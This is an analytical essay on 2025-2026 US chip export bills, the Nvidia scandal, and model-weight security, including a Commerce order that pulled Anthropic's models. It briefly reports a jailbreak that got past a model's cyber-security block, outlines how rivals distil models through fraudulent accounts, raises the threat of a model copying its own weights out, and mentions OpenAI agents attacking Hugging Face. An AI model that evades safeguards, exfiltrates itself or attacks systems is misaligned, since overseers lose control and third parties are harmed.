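Huang's one concession that mattered to the bills was that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips there. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules. Asked about Megaspeed, he said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying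 to the public and to investors. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after hearing Teter that Nvidia probably had the compliance controls of a company making chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

Nvidia also faced a Democratic Congress from January. On 3 November the Democrats had won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, promised to investigate both the administration and Nvidia's leadership. If the bills failed in December, they would lapse with the old Congress, but their sponsors could reintroduce them in the new one, where the president, Nvidia's main protector, would have fewer allies. Nvidia began looking for Democratic lobbyists.

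### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban

Mast introduced the first version in December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the H200 sales. It would have required the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Congress would then have had 30 days to block the licence by joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish think tank, pointed out that Congress had reviewed arms sales in this way since 1976.

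The president can veto a joint resolution, which weakens that precedent. In 2019 Congress voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. A president who had approved a chip sale would presumably also veto a resolution against it, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to block the sale.

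The Republican Jim Banks introduced the Senate version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), with Warren in April 2026. It relies on outright bans instead and has no joint-resolution clause. Congress would get 30 days' notice of a licence but would have to pass an ordinary law to stop it.

The April text sorts data-centre chips into two classes. BIS would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. The main threshold for this class is a TPP of 21,000. "Covered" chips fall below that threshold, and BIS could license them case by case.

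| Chip | TPP | Why the April text applies | Result for a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Reads memory at 4,000 GB/s; the limit is 1,400 | Licence possible, after notice to Congress |
| H200 | 15,832 | TPP above 4,800 | Licence possible, after notice to Congress |
| A new chip as fast as the H200, first sold after 1 January 2026 | 15,832 | New chips face the ban from a TPP of 4,800 | Refusal |
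| Blackwell | About 40,000 | TPP above 21,000 | Refusal |

The memory speed test covers the H20. The drafters also anticipated another chip like the A800, so although Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200, it could not release a new chip of the same power for the Chinese market.

The bill would cancel every existing licence for covered chips, including those for the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May. BIS would then refuse all new applications until 14 days after the department and other agencies sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so a department that wanted to resume H200 sales would have good reason to write it quickly.

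After that, BIS would have to certify before each sale that the buyer would not help China's military or surveillance, that the sale would not leave American buyers short of chips, and that it would not harm the American lead in total installed computing power. The last condition is vague. Read literally, it would block nearly every sale, since each chip that reaches China narrows the lead a little. But an official who wanted to approve the 880,000 chips could point out that their computing power is about 3% of what David Feith expected America to produce in 2026.

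### Eighteen months or permanent

Reports differ on how long the ban on the best chips would last. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland wrote on 4 December that the act aimed to block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues described a November draft that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them.

The April text may explain the difference. Its ban has no end date, but BIS could revise the thresholds starting 24 months after the strategy reached Congress, if the revision did not harm national security and an interagency committee approved it by majority vote. If the negotiators kept this arrangement but shortened the wait to 18 months, both reports would be accurate. This is a guess, because the negotiators had not yet released the final text.

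Trump had often said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban would keep his stated policy but take away his freedom to change it. Goldstein and Salib propose a trade in which the president threatens China's chip supply, then offers relief in return for a slowdown. A ban in law would make the threat more believable, since Beijing could no longer expect Nvidia to lobby it away, but the president could no longer make the most valuable offer on his own. BIS could raise the thresholds to reward China for slowing down only if it judged that doing so would not harm American security. Otherwise, Congress would have to change the law in the middle of a negotiation.

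Another clause would loosen controls by letting vetted American companies put covered chips in most countries without a licence, provided they kept ownership of the chips, passed yearly audits and installed no more than half of their computing power abroad. The AI Diffusion Framework had a similar rule about keeping half at home, but it also limited how much could go to any one country. Under this clause, an American cloud company could build a very large cluster in the Gulf. Someone who wanted few places to be capable of frontier training would have no reason to welcome that.

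### The MATCH Act and the allies

The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print nearly as finely if the factory exposes each layer several times, but this is slow and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, uses this method to make Huawei's AI processors. Industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many wafers and twice the machine time for the same output. One estimate puts the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories at 340 or more, and says the total has more than doubled since late 2023.

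The MATCH Act is meant to stop them buying more. The Senate's version covers all immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article that opposes the act, describes how it would work:

1. The administration would have 150 days to persuade allied governments to adopt equivalent controls.
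2. It could extend the talks once, by up to 90 days. That makes 240 days in all, which is the deadline in the House version.
3. If officials then certified that an ally had not gone along, that diplomacy had failed and that delay was doing material harm, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to the ally's machines.

Jake Sullivan had chosen in 2022 not to force the Dutch and Japanese in this way. The act would let a president negotiate but not abandon the effort.

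The newsletter argues that Trump already has all the leverage he needs and that a fixed deadline would take choices away from him. Its best example is from 2024, when the Dutch government updated its controls and took over from Washington the licensing of two ASML machines. But the example also helps the act's supporters, since the Dutch acted after Washington had imposed its own rule.

The act would reach well beyond AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and without new DUV machines it could not expand production. China also accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and a bigger share of revenue at Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the toolmakers use that money for the research that keeps them ahead.

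The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said he would raise the act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the European Union joined the Dutch in objecting three days later. The toolmakers had already won one concession. An earlier draft would have barred companies like ASML from servicing machines they had sold to restricted Chinese factories, but the version in the defence package allows it with American permission. A lithography specialist who writes under a pseudonym had warned that a ban on servicing would probably hand the machines to a Chinese company that could take them apart and hire ASML's local engineers. The new wording lowers that risk, but it lets BIS decide how long the existing machines keep running, and BIS's policy on licences has changed with each administration and sometimes within one.

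Of the three bills, MATCH probably matters most to the safety argument for leverage, because it would do the most to slow China's own chipmaking. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, gave a different reason for endorsing the act.

### Who pushed, and the reasons they gave

ARI welcomed all three bills in July. Giovanni Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, called them a major step in "protecting America's competitive edge in AI". The group said that American leadership was at risk if competitors like China got the best chips, which is a plain statement of the competition rationale. ARI may well have chosen this argument for its audience. It gave up nothing by doing so, since each rationale supports these bills, and a senator could accept its help without hearing anything about loss of control.

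In his office's statement *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), Senator Jim Banks said the United States was in an "AI arms race" whose winner would decide the future of global military superiority. John Moolenaar of the House select committee on China said Nvidia's conduct had endangered America's lead in the AI race. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Mast's bill had support from FDD Action, ARI and American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours protecting American industry. FDD Action also stressed that American companies should not have to queue behind Chinese ones, an argument carried over from the GAIN AI Act. Republican senator Dave McCormick backed the language on remote access.

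Warren came closest to joining the China and AI safety rationales. She began her remarks at the December hearing by calling for an end to "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But she then set that question aside, saying that whatever people thought of regulating AI, no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American technology against the United States. Her main themes were corruption and Nvidia's profits. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, had just said that there would be a winner in the race "to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option.

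A journalist linked AI risk to the bills more clearly. Talking Points Memo's *Are Tighter Export Controls Coming for NVIDIA Processors?* noted that people who warn of terrible dangers from AI are usually told that America cannot slow down because China would catch up. It argued that anyone who believes this should want very tight controls on the chips that keep America ahead. This is a good argument against an administration that refused to slow AI companies down and approved the H200 in the same year, but it doesn't settle whether America should use the resulting lead to slow down.

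### Sacks and the "safetyists"

David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser and had argued for the chip sales, thought the safety movement had more to do with Huang's fall than this suggests. On the All-In podcast in mid-November, the hosts read out a post claiming that "safetyist groupchats" were jubilant about it. Sacks said that the safetyist groups and effective altruists, whose movement has put a lot of money into AI safety, were "deeply aligned with Anthropic", which had been "funding all of them for years". He added that Nvidia was the main funder of open-source AI, and that with Huang gone nobody would defend it. He thought these groups wanted the government to control all models and chips. Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026), which sympathises with him, gives the fullest account.

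Sacks was right that Anthropic stood to gain. Huang wanted to sell chips to China and to spread models with published weights. Dario Amodei opposed the chip sales and was wary of spreading such models. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its shares then fell while other technology stocks rallied on Huang's return, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*. Anthropic had also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and chip controls. The company said publicly that the group cannot use the money to influence elections, but this does not address what Sacks said about Huang.

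But Sacks offered no evidence that Anthropic or any safety group helped to bring Huang down. The known steps are an intelligence investigation, Rubio's memo, newspaper reports and Huang's own admission. Sacks's account of the money is also wrong in at least one important case, since Open Philanthropy funded CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. Jason Calacanis, one of the podcast's hosts, more plausibly suspected China hawks who had lost the debate over chip sales, though he admitted he was speculating. On the left, Jacobin's *The Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026) described the affair as a gift to hawks such as Rubio and to rival AI companies. The remark about destroying Huang's influence shows that some hawks wanted this result, but it does not prove that they arranged it.

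### What moved the bills

The majority for the controls predated the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 in April, and by July it had advanced versions of all three bills. In mid-July, more than three months before the Times story, the managers of the Senate's defence bill were planning to include all three in a package of amendments, according to a report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Beijing took the plan seriously enough to denounce it as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

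The GAIN AI Act had got about as far in 2025, but Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded the negotiators merging the House and Senate bills to remove it. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the act. Huang now said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies first, and that he did not recall having called the act detrimental to the United States.

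A year later the bills came through the same stage with few changes. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both said they wanted chip restrictions in the final text. On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing, Scott gave the last approval the negotiators needed. Nvidia had also made a concession on 30 November, when it said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its location software, which had been optional.

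The scandal therefore seems to have weakened the lobbying that had previously stopped a willing Congress from acting. Nvidia also had less to defend, because it had already stopped shipping H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from there. The Democrats' victory meant that waiting would not bring better terms. Trump wanted the defence bill for its military spending and for the war with Iran, so Darrell West of Brookings thought he would have to sign almost anything in it, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, expected a trade in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. He put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%.

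Scott's approval then improved the odds. By 4 December the negotiators had not published the combined bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the Dutch prime minister had yet to make his case to Trump, and the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was due before Scott's committee on 17 December.

Safety arguments played little visible part in these events. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but the members of Congress who wrote and cleared the chip bills talked about China's military, Nvidia's honesty and winning the race. Safety groups supplied endorsements and money to a campaign that already had the votes, and it succeeded when its chief opponent was disgraced for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. Warren has promised to fight for limits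 on AI development at home in the new Congress, and she will need the support of senators who did not have to consider such limits when they dealt with the chip bills.

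## Weight security over the same years, and how the two alliances compare

Two months after introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the related danger that China or another adversary would steal the weights of American models. This time he also gave a safety reason, telling them that industry experts had "raised serious concerns about the difficulty of keeping such systems under human control", according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

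Hawks had rarely mentioned that danger when they argued for chip controls. They and AI safety advocates have been allied on weight security since about 2023, and have quarrelled less over it than over chip controls. Until 2026, hardly anyone outside the AI companies had to give anything up for weight security.

### RAND's five levels

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would protect their unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. The promise did not specify how much protection was enough. In May 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which listed 38 ways to steal a model, sorted attackers into five classes by skill and money, and described the security that would probably stop each class.

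| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Resources RAND assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
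| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 3 mostly requires discipline. A company keeps few copies of the weights, gives few people access to them, monitors those people and pays outside hackers to test its defences. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take about five years and help from national security agencies. Level 5 would require networks cut off from the internet, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and new hardware that lets people use a model without being able to read its weights.

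A senator who asks for "better security" may have any of these rows in mind. Level 3 provides much of what someone wants if they fear that criminals will use a stolen model to make a weapon, but it does little for someone who fears Chinese intelligence, who needs at least level 4. Many safety advocates also worry about a threat the table omits, which is that a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend might copy its own weights to an outside computer. Companies now let models work inside their networks with many of an employee's permissions, which could give a model the opportunity to do this.

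### What the companies and the government did

The two rationales appeared together early on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that lax security at the AI companies was handing their secrets to Beijing, and that only a healthy lead would leave room to get safety right. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of the best American model, and the smaller lead makes American leaders less willing to slow down. People who want to use a lead to proceed cautiously therefore have as much reason as hawks to prevent the theft.

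Google DeepMind wrote RAND's security levels into its safety policy in February 2025. It recommended level 2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It also said that one company's precautions would do much less good unless its competitors matched them.

Anthropic tightened its security that May, when it could no longer rule out that its new model would help people make biological weapons. It described more than 100 controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit works because a chatbot's replies are tiny compared with the model. But Anthropic did not claim to stop states that targeted it specifically, and shortly before the announcement it had also excluded the most sophisticated insiders from its standard. Its target is therefore a little below RAND's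 level 3. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had installed fingerprint locks, moved sensitive work to offline machines and blocked most outside connections, partly because of DeepSeek.

The federal government mostly asked developers for information about weight security. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report how they protected the weights, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework's control on weights never took effect. In December 2025, Congress passed a defence act directing the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI companies it buys from. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

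In April 2026 Banks and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked nine AI companies how they detected and guarded against Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). More than two years after RAND proposed its levels, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, still had to ask five companies similar questions at the end of September. In his letter, quoted in Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he wrote that a hostile group with stolen weights could endanger all of humanity, and that China could steal them with one click and wipe out the American lead.

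### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy much of what a model can do without touching its weights. Distillation usually works like this:

1. The copier opens accounts with the company that runs the stronger model, often under false names.
2. It sends the model many thousands of questions in the skills it wants, such as programming.
3. It keeps the good answers, ideally with the reasoning written out.
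4. It trains its own model to predict those answers word by word.

RAND's levels don't protect against this, because the company sends out the answers as part of its normal business. The new model may also learn the skills without the refusals the original developer trained in, which gives safety advocates their own reason to object.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Learning from that much text takes surprisingly few chips. Suppose each exchange contains 2,000 tokens, or 3.2 × 10^10 in all, and that the new model uses 100 billion weights for each token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to read the token and four to work out the adjustments:

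6 × 10^11 × 3.2 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations

That is about a five-thousandth of the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. The 758 H100s that a Chinese company can use in a foreign data centre under the November 2026 rule could finish it in less than a day.

Chip controls limit the steps before and after the copying. The copier needs a good model to start from, and training one takes thousands of times more computing than the copying does. It also needs chips to serve customers and to train the model further through practice. Anthropic's paper on 2028 attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to both distillation and loopholes in the chip controls.

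Stolen weights need chips too, but only a few to begin with. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company announced in July 2026 as an open model, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, and an H200 holds 141:

2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20 chips

So a thief with two dozen chips could run one copy of a model that size, while a company serving a hundred million people needs tens of thousands. Chip controls are therefore a fairly good second line of defence against China's economy or army running on American models, but a poor one against a single group using one copy for an attack.

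In April 2026 the White House warned about the distillation of American models, and the campaign group ARI responded with a letter asking for a halt to chip exports. At the time, the Commerce Department was approving large numbers of H200s for China. ARI's request made sense as a way to limit what Chinese companies could do with copied abilities, but it would not have done much to stop the copying itself, which takes little computing.

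Other proposals target those who copy American models. Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies for stealing American technology. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those who extract them. The committee also found that American firms were supplying some of the data used to train Chinese models, which sanctions on China would not prevent.

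### The licence letter of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It covered foreigners in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

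Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that it had blocked from cyber security work. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), a researcher at Amazon reported a way past the block, and Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

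A second explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, according to a report mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. He lifted all the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with tighter safeguards.

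#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS require a single company to get a licence without publishing a rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, he cited the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation covering goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

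The second ground is hard to reconcile with an order that also covered Canadians. The larger problem is that BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 indicating that using software over the internet is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, meant to change that, had not become law. According to Harvard Law Review, the department might have argued that particular dangerous answers were exports, but the letter named the models themselves. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

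Rozenshtein thought a control on the weights alone would have had a firmer legal basis. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, but not ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

#### Who approved

Sacks had argued for selling chips to China, and he now defended cutting off America's allies from a model on the grounds that Anthropic had put sales ahead of safety. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to stop working with Anthropic, which had objected to some military uses of its models. Neither man had led the fight for chip controls, as Banks had. Banks's letter about weights went out before the order, so it doesn't show what he thought of it.

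Safety advocates wanted the government to have a power like this one but disliked how Lutnick used it. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary cases but that this decision had not followed clear rules. MacKenzie's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model* quotes his warning that America could lose its lead and that dangerous technology could get through. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order the "worst version" of the licensing system that many safety advocates had long wanted.

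Critics with other priorities were harsher. AI Village, a group of security researchers, helped write an open letter against the order. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had read the Amazon findings and thought they showed ordinary defensive work. In August a group of senators complained that Commerce and Anthropic had settled the matter out of public view. In their letter, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published, they acknowledged that the security concerns may have been real.

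### Six points of comparison

The table compares the two alliances at the end of 2026. The right-hand column covers securing the weights and the newer attempts to control who may use a model, because the same people have often asked for both.

| | Chip coalition | Weight-security coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | China hawks in both parties, former Biden officials, Anthropic, ARI | Many of the same people, with RAND and several leading AI companies |
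| Who pays | Chipmakers and toolmakers, in lost sales | AI companies, in money and slower work; customers too, if they lose access |
| Who opposes | Nvidia, the chip industry's trade association, allied governments, Beijing | Hardly anyone, until a measure limits access or publication |
| Who decides | BIS and the president, with Congress trying to bind them | Each company, until an official steps in |
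| How people measure success | By counting chips | By the absence of known thefts |
| Where the reasons conflict | Limits on allies, older chips, what to do with the lead | Allied access, foreign staff, open release, slower launches |

The chip coalition had to make an industry lose money for other people's safety. Nvidia gave up its China revenue, and ASML stands to lose some of its own. An AI company that guards its weights protects property that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so it has its own reason to pay for security. That incentive is still too weak, because if thieves use a stolen model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who are not the company's customers or shareholders. Google DeepMind's remark about competitors describes the same problem, since a thief needs only one careless company.

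The federal government sets chip export policy, so a change of president or a phone call to BIS can alter it for everyone, as the repeal of the AI Diffusion Framework and the H200 decision showed. Each company sets its own standard for securing model weights, so no single reversal can undo them all. But a company can easily lower its standard, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its own in 2025, and outsiders will often learn of a change only if the company publishes it.

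Hawks and safety advocates can use numbers to argue about chips. Brian Mast could publish licensing records, and analysts could work out what 880,000 chips would do. Nobody can do the same for stolen weights, because a theft can go unnoticed. Alper reports that few thefts of weights are known. That could mean that the defences work or that the thieves avoided detection, and a company has little incentive to settle the question publicly. The chip coalition's members fell out partly because they could see what was leaking and disagreed about whether it mattered. Members of the weight-security coalition have had much less to disagree about, but they also don't know how well their efforts are working.

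### Where weight security should strain

The chip coalition divided when a measure burdened friendly countries or American companies, or when someone asked what the lead was for. If that record is a guide, weight security should face difficulties in four areas.

**Allied access.** The AI Diffusion Framework angered European governments and divided the hawks. The same thing happened over eighteen days with the June letter. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The French president said that Europe could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

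Competitors took advantage of the order. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download, according to Lawfare, and a Japanese company soon advertised a model free of export-control risk. Z.ai must have already been building its model before the order, but it changed its sales pitch in response.

The next dispute will probably be over where the weights are stored. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) advises smaller countries to seek guarantees of access and to run models on machines they control. Running a closed American model this way would mean storing a copy of its weights in, say, Paris or Seoul. Hawks who want allies to use American AI should favour this, but anyone who wants fewer places where weights could be stolen should not. Safety advocates may be divided, since Britain's AI Security Institute does some of the best outside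 testing of American models.

Banks helped write a provision for the defence bill that would make AI companies with government contracts report possible insider threats. He is particularly concerned about Chinese nationals, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Hawks can easily support screening by nationality, but the companies depend on foreign researchers, some of whom work on safety. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on weights could lock out the people needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

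Screening by nationality also misses insiders with American passports, and it does nothing to stop a model from copying itself. Self-copying looked less remote after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Banks responded in August by asking Bessent about oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). A rule that limited what any employee or AI agent could do with the weights would serve both camps, but it would inconvenience everyone at the company, not only its foreign staff.

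Safety advocates also have goals that conflict with weight security. Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but each evaluator is another person who could leak the weights. Letting foreign inspectors check an agreement with China would be even harder to reconcile with security.

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to anyone who might otherwise steal them, so someone worried about misuse will want to limit publication once models become dangerous enough. Hawks are divided on such limits. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese open models had already spread through the American economy, as Huawei's equipment once spread through American phone networks, and recommended that the country "Build the American Alternative". A hawk who takes that advice wants American companies to publish strong models soon.

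The stronger the published models are, the less there is to gain from guarding the weights of the others. In July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models. On 41 tasks that required breaking into a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. It completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten tries, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, and the first result comes from a single benchmark. But if the gap is about that size, the closed models' weights are still worth stealing, though less so each time someone publishes a better model.

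**Slower launches.** Strict security slows researchers down. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it cost a company a fifth of its useful computing. With computing and software together improving fourteenfold a year, as in the earlier estimate of what a slowdown would cost, the delay would be:

12 × log(1.25) ÷ log(14) ≈ 1 month

A hawk should accept that, because a successful theft could erase the whole lead of six months or more. Timing is a bigger problem. RAND expected level 5 to take about five years, so a rule against training more capable models until level 5 is ready would stop American companies for years while Chinese companies continued. Some safety advocates would welcome such a pause if China joined it, but a hawk who wants the largest possible lead could not agree to it.

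The June order was a small early example. An official told Axios that Fable should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Even that short delay led ARI to complain that America was putting its lead at risk.

### Why the chip record may be a poor guide

Two alliances are a small sample, and these two are not independent. Anthropic, ARI and Banks belong to both. Matheny founded the centre that made the case for chip controls and then ran the institute that defined the security levels. If these members fall out, perhaps over Amodei's call to slow down, the same quarrel could damage both alliances, and that would not be two separate failures. The shared membership could also help, because hawks and safety advocates who have worked together on chips for years may settle a dispute over foreign staff more easily than strangers would.

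The most important difference is that no company loses a market when another company secures its model weights. Nvidia lobbied heavily to defeat the GAIN AI Act, but no business has a comparable reason to lobby for weaker security at Anthropic or OpenAI. Much of the chip coalition's trouble came from hawks whom chip sellers had persuaded. The hawks might stay united much longer on weight security because no seller is lobbying them.

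That holds only for guarding the file. When Lutnick restricted who could use the model, Anthropic lost its whole market for Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and its customers lost a product in the middle of their work. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers. A restriction on publishing weights would also have wealthy opponents. In July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Anthropic did not sign. Formosa Deportiva says OpenAI didn't either, but TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reports that it quietly did.

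The companies argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them adds to the risk. This is a serious argument, and some safety advocates who want independent researchers to study models would accept part of it. But Nvidia also sells chips to people who run open models on their own machines, and would lose some of those sales if the strongest models stayed closed. The history of chip controls is therefore likely to be a better guide to fights over access and publication than to the routine work of preventing theft.
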